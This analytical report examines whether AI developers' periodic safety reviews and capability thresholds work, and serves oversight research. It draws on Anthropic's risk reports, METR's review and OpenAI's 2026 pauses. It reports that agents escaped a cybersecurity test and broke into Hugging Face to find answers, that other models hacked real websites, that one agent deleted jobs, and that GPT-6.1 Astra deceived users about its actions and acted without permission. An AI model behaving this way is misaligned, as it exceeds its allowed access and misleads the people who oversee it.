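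Reviewers are also more likely to look for problems if there is time and money to fix them. Officials on the Australian programme treated its start date as non-negotiable, so anyone who raised a serious problem threatened the whole schedule. A nuclear review held every ten years has an advantage because operators know years ahead that they will have to plan and pay for improvements.

Regulators could check whether a review still works by counting the changes it leads to, as Rae and Alexander's proposal for research implies. But reviewers who need to show results could inflate the count by recommending trivial changes. Regulators could instead insert serious errors into a copy of the safety case and count how many the reviewers find, which would be harder to manipulate. If the reviewers found only one error in 20, a later report of no problems would be little evidence that a safety case was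 sound.

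## Have the reviews of frontier models become repetitive?

Anthropic's reviews of its own models have repeated some verdicts almost word for word, but they still contain new information. Its August 2026 review disclosed new safety failures, raised one risk rating and corrected another from six months earlier. The correction concerned something the earlier review had left out, so a better argument about the topics it did cover would not have prevented the error.

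Anthropic has the longest public series of these reviews. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as practice, and knew of no similar document from another frontier developer. It covers only sabotage, in which an AI model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a risk report every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports cover all the company's public models, plus internal ones that could pose significant extra risk. Unlike the system cards published with each new model, they assess overall and marginal risk.

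| | October 2025 (pilot) | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable model assessed | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Model 2", for internal use only |
| Sabotage or misalignment | Very low, but not completely negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Outside the scope | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Outside the scope | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
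| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Outside the scope | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| New evidence | All of it | A staff survey and tests of Opus 4.6 | A test based on Anthropic's own research problems, and disclosures of safety failures |
| Carried over | Nothing | Experience with earlier models | Eight routes to harm and much of the discussion of weapons filters |
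| Thresholds | No change | A new policy, version 3.0 | New wording for automated research and new types of weapon |
| Outside review of the report | METR | METR, on automated research only | None at publication |

None of these reviews had a numerical target. Bowman and colleagues chose the title "risk report" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a level set in advance. Meeting a number therefore can't explain the repetition in this series, although a company can grow used to reporting "very low" risk even without a target.

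### The same words for different models

Anthropic described the risk of sabotage in nearly the same words in October and February, although Opus 4.6 had replaced Opus 4 as its most capable model. It also used the February wording in a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgements about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

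Some of the repetition comes from Anthropic's argument that if a new model resembles its predecessors, their good behaviour is evidence about the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the February review, has an appendix on Opus 4.6's continuity with past models. The company cites this continuity as a reason to trust its tests and to expect the model to behave in use as it did in testing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, also has a section on experience with earlier models.

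This kind of argument gets weaker when a model is much more capable than the last. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview equalled several ordinary releases. The argument can also mislead if every model in the series has the same undetected problem. Similarly, each safe shuttle flight made NASA's reviewers more confident about loose foam that nobody had fixed.

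A reader can't always tell whether a rating has changed. In the summary table of its February report, Anthropic rates the risk from automated research "very low", but in the body it calls the risk "low for the time being". Its August rating of "low" is therefore higher than the one in the table but the same as the one in the body. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) treats it as no change. As thezvi points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" do not seem to have strict definitions.

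Probabilities would make changes easier to see, and Anthropic's August report contains some for a catastrophe with a new type of weapon. In thezvi's account, Anthropic gives each well-resourced group a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop one. Each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, is 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures and then the high ones gives, for each group,

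0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000 per decade

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500 per decade.

With ten such groups, the range would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the overall range thezvi reports. Anthropic considers the top figure, 0.2% a year, a high estimate, while thezvi thinks it is too low even without AI.

These figures describe the chance of the event, not how much Anthropic's models add to it. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so the range could not show whether a developer met a precise limit. But if Anthropic included in every report a similar range for the risk its models add, readers could see when and at which step its estimate changed.

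### METR's review of the section on automated research

The most detailed outside criticism in the series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers one of the four risks in the February report. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

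Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show how much more it could do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

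The result was not unanimous either, as five of the 16 participants first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and said they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It mentioned the five in the system card for Opus 4.6, but wrote in the risk report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

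METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. It did not ask anyone who had underestimated the model to reconsider, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's introduction that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared under a label about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

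METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. AI could speed up progress dramatically before that point, for example if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

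METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence outside the original report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It would be risky for Anthropic to reuse this kind of argument for a much more capable model, because the same survey could produce the same reassuring result when it was no longer true.

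METR wrote two versions of its review. The second accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, and drops two criticisms. The significant one was that Anthropic had miscounted the missing answer. The minor one was that Anthropic had slightly overstated the result by leaving out the word "modest" when it described the software improvements. METR kept its other criticisms and its overall finding. The expected corrections would make the description of the survey more accurate but would not improve the survey itself.

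The review also shows how hard it is for outsiders to keep up with new models. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic both versions on 27 April. On 7 April, Anthropic published its risk update for Mythos Preview, a far more capable model to which METR's findings do not apply. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It did not do so or remove any text, but METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive information.

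### 133 million conversations without weapons filters

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. For the next eleven months, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records that reviewers would have needed to notice the problem. Outside companies vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped a person who wanted to make a weapon.

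When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

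A clean random sample of 30 is reassuring but not conclusive, because it rules out, with 95% confidence, only a problem rate above about 10% in the conversations it came from. The result also depends on how many of the dangerous conversations among the 133 million the automatic search would have caught. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

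The gap was open when Anthropic wrote its February report. The company now says that report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August it raised its February rating for known types of weapon from "very low" to "low". Its main concern was that, having overlooked one gap this large, it had probably overlooked others.

Outside review did not catch the problem. METR had looked only at the section on automated research, and a reviewer who checked the argument about weapons line by line might have missed it too, because the platforms did not appear in it. Somebody has to compare the report with a full list of the ways people can access the models to find such a gap.

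Anthropic raised its misalignment rating for a similar reason. It cited incidents in cybersecurity tests but wrote that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", so the rise reflects greater uncertainty. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI led it to review old tests.

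Anthropic had just learned that its analysis was more likely to be wrong than it had thought, so both changes follow Ord and colleagues' advice to allow for flawed analysis. The higher ratings are evidence that the company did not just repeat its old conclusion.

### What else was new in August

The August report runs to 186 pages, and thezvi, who had been sceptical of periodic reports, judged almost all of it to be meaningfully new. Much of the new material consists of mistakes that Anthropic had no obligation to disclose:

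- In several training runs, the company had accidentally let a model's written reasoning influence its training reward. This affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. The company had believed more than once that it had fixed almost all such leaks, then found others.
- A bug taught an early version of Mythos 5 to misbehave when it should have taught the model only to report its misbehaviour. Anthropic restarted the training from before the error.
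- An AI agent with access to sensitive computers deleted other jobs running on them, apparently by accident.
- Anthropic trained several generations of models on records of an experiment about deceptive AI, which it had meant to exclude. The filters for removing them had been wrongly configured, and nobody had noticed.

The last example is the closest to the problem of repetitive reviews. Anthropic knew about the danger and had a safeguard against it, but for several model generations nobody checked that the safeguard worked. In a case like this, each review can repeat "we exclude this material" without anyone being dishonest.

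Most of these discoveries did not come from the periodic review. Anthropic found the excluded records while investigating odd behaviour in a recent model. An outside tip in April 2026 revealed that a few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. They used one of these models, Mythos Preview, without its biological filters for about two weeks. The reports have been useful mainly because they gave Anthropic a regular occasion to publish its failures and reconsider its ratings.

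Anthropic also found new ways to measure progress, since its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. One new test, CoBench, consists of problems from Anthropic's past research, and a model has to find the underlying cause of each. Anthropic left out the problems Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, and thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff.

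| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Mythos Preview's score is artificially low because Anthropic removed the problems that were easiest for it. Comparing Model 2 with Mythos 5 is fairer, and their scores differ by 12.5 percentage points. Two more gains of that size would take a model past 85%. Unlike "low, with less confidence", these figures show readers roughly how much room is left. However, a model that can diagnose problems may still be poor at choosing which research to do.

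Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models now write a large majority of its code. The company believes AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, which is its threshold.

### Old routes to harm and new thresholds

Some parts of the reports have hardly changed. In February, Anthropic listed eight ways in which a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as influencing decisions inside a major government. The August list has the same eight in the same order, with small changes of wording. Keeping the list makes the reports easy to compare, but reviewers may become so familiar with these eight routes that they stop looking for others. thezvi argues that if a company has planned its defences around a list of risks, success against that list is weak evidence of how it would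 handle a surprise.

By contrast, Anthropic changed its threshold for new types of weapon from AI that could "significantly help" people make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may give significant help to relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. Models that give such help might well have met the old threshold.

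The change is defensible, because nearly any good reference tool might significantly help a team of experts, whereas a model that replaces a rare specialist removes a real obstacle. But it also means the two reports can't be compared directly. A reader who sees "below the threshold" in both could conclude that little has changed, even though the models had improved and the threshold had moved. Anthropic could avoid this by judging each model against both the old and the new wording for at least one report.

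### Less outside review

METR reviewed the whole pilot report in 2025, including the passages withheld from the public, and Anthropic (2025) asked it whether withholding them was right. A separate internal team also wrote a review. Both teams agreed with the risk rating but questioned some of the evidence and arguments, and Bowman and colleagues substantially revised their analysis during the process. They also changed how they trained models to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor, which is the clearest sign in the series that a review changed the work as well as the document.

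METR reviewed only one section of the February 2026 report and the separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have demanded an outside review of the August report but had not done so by the time of publication.

Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the August draft. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, its review called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, but also "more reassuring than the full record supports". The section relied on a method for excluding training data, and the review pointed out that this method had failed repeatedly. It also objected that Anthropic had left out an important incident entirely when it could have described it in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been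 worth covering in more detail had there been more time.

The model's review is a poor replacement for an outside review because Anthropic trained the model, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish its criticisms. The model also belongs to the family whose safety was in question, and it may miss the same problems the company does. Still, the review was more critical than one might expect, and few outsiders could read so much internal material.

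### System cards and other developers

Anthropic uses its system cards to update the latest risk report instead of starting again. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on how the new biological tests affect the analysis in the most recent risk report, and another, less than a page long, on how the model changes the analysis of automated research. The card then gives examples of the model's failings compared with human researchers, including fabrication and ignored corrections.

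This is a sensible way to avoid repeating 100 pages for every release, but each card depends on the last full report being sound. If that report leaves out a group of users, a card that describes only what the new model changes will probably leave them out too.

Information can also get lost between documents, as the five dissenting answers in the Opus 4.6 survey did. Anthropic corrected another document, its update on Mythos Preview, just three days after publishing it. It changed several passages, including one to clarify that it had tested only one key part of its monitoring system.

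OpenAI avoids repetition by allowing itself to skip a six-monthly update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. This saves work, but such a rule would not have prompted anyone at Anthropic to look for the problem with the contractors' conversations, which had nothing to do with a change in capabilities. OpenAI's verdicts can change too, as the one on Astra did, but readers have less to compare. The Next Web wrote in August that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything similar about failures in their own safeguards.

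### Routine, or a risk that stayed low?

Repeated verdicts of low risk are correct if the risk has stayed low. Two signs can help distinguish careful reviews from routine ones: outsiders with their own evidence reach the same verdict, and later discoveries don't show that the company failed to look for problems.

The evidence mostly suggests that the risk from automated research really was low in February. METR reached the same conclusion from its own tests, though it rejected much of Anthropic's argument. For known types of weapon, the February rating was partly the result of not looking for evidence of risk. No attack is known to have resulted, but Anthropic no longer stands by that rating.

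Sabotage is harder to judge. METR endorsed the rating in the pilot report. Nobody has reported a catastrophe of this kind, but probably nobody would have even if the risk were several times higher than Anthropic thought. thezvi agreed with several of Anthropic's individual claims but found the arguments weaker than expected, and would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

It is also too early to say that the reviews have become repetitive. Three general reports in ten months are a very short series compared with nuclear reviews, which happen every ten years, and each report covered more capable models than the last. Reviews are more likely to become repetitive when a technology stops changing quickly. For now, the technology is changing so fast that Anthropic's tests and arguments can become outdated before an outside reviewer finishes reading them.

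### Keeping a safety case up to date

One remedy is to connect a safety case to live measurements. The developer lists the claims its argument depends on and gives each one a measurable indicator and a limit. If an indicator passes its limit, the developer has to reopen that part of the argument immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled report.

Suppose a safety case claims that every conversation with an outside user passes through the weapons filters. The indicator would be the share of those conversations with a recorded filter result, and anything below 100% would raise an alarm. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the alarm would have gone off in May 2025, eleven months before the company closed the gap in filtering. A check of the filter records alone would have missed the problem, because the unfiltered conversations produced no records. The developer would therefore have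 to count conversations independently, for example from billing data.

For automated research, METR recommends tracking how efficiently algorithms use computing power over time and how much companies spend on inputs to AI research. These figures could give earlier warning than a staff survey. METR also recommends larger surveys with neutral wording and an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%. A developer could add a trigger based on test scores. For example, if Anthropic thinks 85% on CoBench would mean that a model could replace its researchers, it could commit to reopening its argument at 75%.

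Anthropic already updates its analysis by hand when it releases an important model, as it did for Mythos Preview. Live indicators would help most with changes between releases, such as a faulty setting or a new group of users. They can't track dangers that nobody has listed. They can also become outdated, like Anthropic's older tests, which kept producing results after they had stopped measuring progress.

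More frequent updates do not fix a poor argument, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* found significant limitations in how alignment researchers have borrowed the safety-case method. The Nimrod safety case left out crews and engineers. An AI developer could avoid that mistake by involving the staff who manage contractors, run the training systems and handle incidents, because they are more likely than the people who write a risk report to know about an unfiltered platform.

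METR worked through the claims that Anthropic had chosen to make in one section. An outside reviewer could instead make an independent list of who can use the models, through which systems and with which safeguards, before reading the company's report. Anything on that list that the report leaves out would need an explanation, even if the rest of the argument had become familiar.

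## Have thresholds pushed AI developers' safety work forward or held it back?

Thresholds have both advanced safety work and held it back. At Anthropic, one capability threshold led to safeguards the company probably would not have built otherwise, but a much harder one gave staff little they could work towards. At OpenAI, most of the new safety work in 2026 followed incidents, although a threshold caused one of the pauses. No frontier developer has worked under a limit on the probability of harm, so this evidence comes from capability thresholds and ratings in words, such as "very low".

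### What one threshold achieved at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, gave the most detailed account from inside a company when he explained his reasons for the rewrite in February 2026. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He saw the old policy's effects firsthand, but he was also defending a change he had spent a year pushing for.

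He had hoped the original policies would make companies hurry to build the safeguards they had publicly tied to capabilities, if only to avoid embarrassment. He also hoped the policies would give lawmakers common practices to turn into rules later, and that tests linked to particular dangers would help people agree on how risky AI was. He says a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

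The clearest success was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's old policy required a set of protections called ASL-3 for any model that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons, and the company activated them in May 2025. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without something very like the policy.

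Researchers worked on the weapons filters largely because of the policy, but many other teams also had to help. Engineers had to build the filters into products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and decide who could have an exemption. Companies that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, so it helped that the goal was public and had the leadership's support.

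Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The coordination was less complete than his account suggests. When he wrote it, the filters had been off for months on the platforms used by Anthropic's outside contractors, and the company had not yet noticed.

Publishing the reasons for a decision had a smaller but useful effect. Anthropic had written a report on why its protections met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later considered loosening a filter or granting an exemption, somebody often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

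The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic built up its security work faster and concentrated on protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It put much of the effort into a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

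Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop skilled employees with permission to use the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not have to, and he says Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the new limits on data.

### Why the next threshold did not work

The next two sets of protections, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were far more demanding, and staff generally understood them to require protecting the weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would reach capabilities that required these protections within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect would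 be similar.

Anthropic's work lost focus after the ASL-3 effort, and Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared because the next target was out of reach. Staff could gamble on long shots, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. His explanation differs from the incentive argument, which predicts that a company will relax after it meets a target.

The harder threshold also put pressure on risk assessment, because the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. His account still gives first-hand support to the worry that limits encourage low risk estimates, and he has no obvious reason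 to make his employer look bad.

Karnofsky concludes that a good safety goal is ambitious but achievable. The old policy's goals came from judgements about what would make the risk low, and nobody had checked whether the company could meet them. A limit on the probability of harm would have the same weakness, because the developer would start from an acceptable risk and work back to the safeguards it required. If Karnofsky is right, such a limit would motivate staff most when set slightly beyond what they could already achieve.

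But a requirement can be correct even if nobody can meet it. If a model is too dangerous without protection from state-backed thieves, it remains too dangerous when nobody can provide that protection. Karnofsky answers that a single company would achieve little by stopping, because some of its competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky uses "grey zone" for a situation in which a developer can't make a good case that a risk is low or a convincing case that it is high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

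Even with a numerical limit, the evidence may not show whether the risk is acceptable, and the outcome then depends on who has to prove what. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year, and careful assessors can say only that the risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50. The developer has to stop if the rule requires it to show that the risk is below the limit, but it can continue if the rule requires it to stop only when someone shows that the risk is above the limit.

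A developer's willingness to be cautious also depends on how much caution would disrupt its business. In 2025 Anthropic erred on the side of caution because it could add filters and keep selling its models. At the next threshold, the same caution could have meant a pause of several years.

Karnofsky once expected companies to cross a recognisable line, early enough to prevent serious harm but late enough for governments to take the warning seriously. He now expects a long period in which it is unclear whether they have crossed it. He thinks a company that paused alone during this period would look alarmist and might make later warnings less credible. He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but does not trust himself to define them in advance.

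### What critics say the rewrite removed

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy separates three things that the old thresholds had combined. It uses recommendations for the whole industry to describe what it would take to keep risk low, risk reports to describe the current risk, and a public roadmap for the company's plans.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the pressure disappeared along with the firm commitments. Outsiders valued the old levels because they tied the company's hands, or at least forced it to admit when it had broken its word. Now Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and also decides whether the argument is good. In thezvi's view, a company can always convince itself if enough depends on the answer. He also worries that Anthropic will no longer keep itself able to pause, so that a pause may not even be considered when it is needed.

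Others he cites go further. One argues that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself has failed if it cannot trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause. Peter Wildeford thinks it would be a sign of failure if Anthropic did not follow the rules it recommends to everyone else, at least while it is ahead.

Karnofsky replies that the old policy worked because everyone knew which goals the company had announced, and anyone who endangered them met resistance. He says it never made staff put safety above every other aim. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews still give people a strong incentive to meet such goals, though he concedes it is weaker than the threat of having to stop training. He also expected companies to abandon a promise to pause as soon as it became expensive, and thought it better to admit this early than to discover it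 at the last moment.

Events since February support each side on one point. Karnofsky predicted that risk reports would be more honest if a bad rating did not force the company to stop, and thezvi agreed that this was likely. In August, Anthropic did raise two of its ratings and disclose a long list of mistakes. But the rewrite did not end the temptation to move a threshold, since Anthropic also reworded its threshold for new types of weapon, setting a standard its models were less likely to meet.

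Anthropic has also slowed down without a rule requiring it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company decided to delay the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said no safety incident had prompted the decision. This counts against the fear that Anthropic would not even consider a pause, but six weeks is far shorter than the years the old policy might have required.

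### The roadmap goals

Anthropic's roadmap contains dated goals that it calls public goals, to distinguish them from commitments. thezvi lists these examples:

| Deadline | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | A plan for policymakers on how to make the whole industry safe |
| 1 October 2026 | Keeping the written principles for Claude's behaviour up to date and assessing whether models follow them |
| 1 January 2027 | World-class internal red-teaming and fully automated investigation of attacks |
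| 1 January 2027 | Progress towards monitoring everything that happens in the company's AI development |
| 1 July 2027 | Better security across the board |

Anthropic also plans to finish some very ambitious security research before AI can automate research in key fields, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. The broad security goal addresses Karnofsky's complaint that the old policy drew too much attention to a few measures.

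Before adopting a goal, the company asked the people who would carry it out whether it was feasible and whether the company might later regret the effort. The company can change its goals, but says it will try not to weaken them just because it has failed to meet them.

Some of the goals are easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has published a plan for policymakers, but whether its red-teaming is "world-class" is a matter of opinion. None of the goals sets a limit on the remaining risk, so Anthropic could meet all of them and still have models that are too dangerous.

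thezvi finds the goals and safeguards too modest for automated research. They cover misuse, theft and dangerous tendencies already present in a model. He thinks the central danger is that AI will start improving itself so quickly that it outsmarts its developers, and he does not see how these measures would prepare Anthropic for that.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI kept its thresholds, and it stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. Its stated reasons let readers compare the effect of a threshold with the effect of things going wrong.

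| When | What OpenAI stopped or held back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | Research work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet | The incident |
| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
| Announced on 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the start of its largest planned run | Both |
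| After 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training had gained limited internet access |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests |

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test answers. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

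OpenAI's pause of work on Astra on 7 August is the best example of a threshold changing what a developer did. Fiegerman (2026), in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*, reported that OpenAI acted because it could not "rule out" that Astra would reach the Critical level. OpenAI's policy already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

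Karnofsky had written that no frontier company would significantly slow its AI development on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause is at least a partial counterexample, though it covered only some work on a single model, and the company released GPT-6 Astra about a month later.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model behaved worse than its predecessor, not because it had become too capable. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive about which actions it had taken and more often pressed ahead without asking the user for permission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company could well make the same choice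 without any safety policy.

### Thresholds or incidents?

In its own statements, OpenAI mostly attributes its safety work to incidents. In August its head of research, Mia Glaese, told reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another incident like the Hugging Face one, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. In November, OpenAI also said its stronger safeguards dated from that incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, similar case, in which the company paused internal access to another model after failures that its existing tests had missed, then built new tests from those failures.

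OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named two causes for the August slowdown, the incident and the early evidence about Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) helps separate some of their effects. It reports that OpenAI began monitoring all tool use in reinforcement learning and tests for models at or above the level of one called Sol. After the finding on 7 August, OpenAI extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applied the strictest security controls to Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* adds that much of the Astra work was still suspended after training of the other models had resumed. The threshold thus led to broader monitoring and a longer stop for Astra, in addition to the changes that followed the incident.

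Even this comparison is uncertain. OpenAI judged Astra only about three weeks after the break-in, when its leaders had strong reason to be careful. The break-in was also evidence of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have judged Astra less strictly, or it might have made the same decision and received less attention for it.

Earlier warnings had less effect. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported that two employees told top executives months before the incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to release the models on time. The report relies on messages the reporters saw and on anonymous employees, but it fits Pachocki's admission that the company was not monitoring the model.

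This is a serious criticism of capability thresholds, because a threshold can prompt safeguards in time only if the developer recognises that a model is close to it. OpenAI decided how closely to watch a model partly by estimating what it could do, and the estimate was too low. A model below the Critical level also faced fewer requirements during training and testing, which is when the Hugging Face incident happened.

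OpenAI's experience in 2026 also influenced its November proposal for shared limits on capability. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports Pachocki's view that AI could drive fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring improves. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI also cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for shared standards. This reasoning is similar to Karnofsky's argument about pausing alone, but OpenAI presented it after it had paused.

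### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

The guidelines cover training methods that discourage bad behaviour, secure environments that contain the model, and monitoring while it runs. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how the review would work:

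1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders review the case, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

If staff do not respond to an urgent safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. A new problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause every run that depends on that safety case. The leader of a run is responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. After investigating a serious incident, OpenAI should publish what it found.

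The dissenting report is the most promising part, because it gives somebody the job of arguing that the run is unsafe. Nobody had that job in the review of the Nimrod aircraft. The individual vetoes also help, since a worried reviewer does not have to persuade the others. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, so a veto would delay their own company's products. The guidelines also set no maximum risk.

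The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. They do include one new kind of threshold, under which developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set levels at which this would block further progress. Such a limit would be useful because test-aware models undermine most of the other evidence in a safety case.

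In November, OpenAI said its safety cases and other new requirements were slowing releases. It had also built a system that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI has also begun to add outside scrutiny, signing agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators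 the same access as employees.

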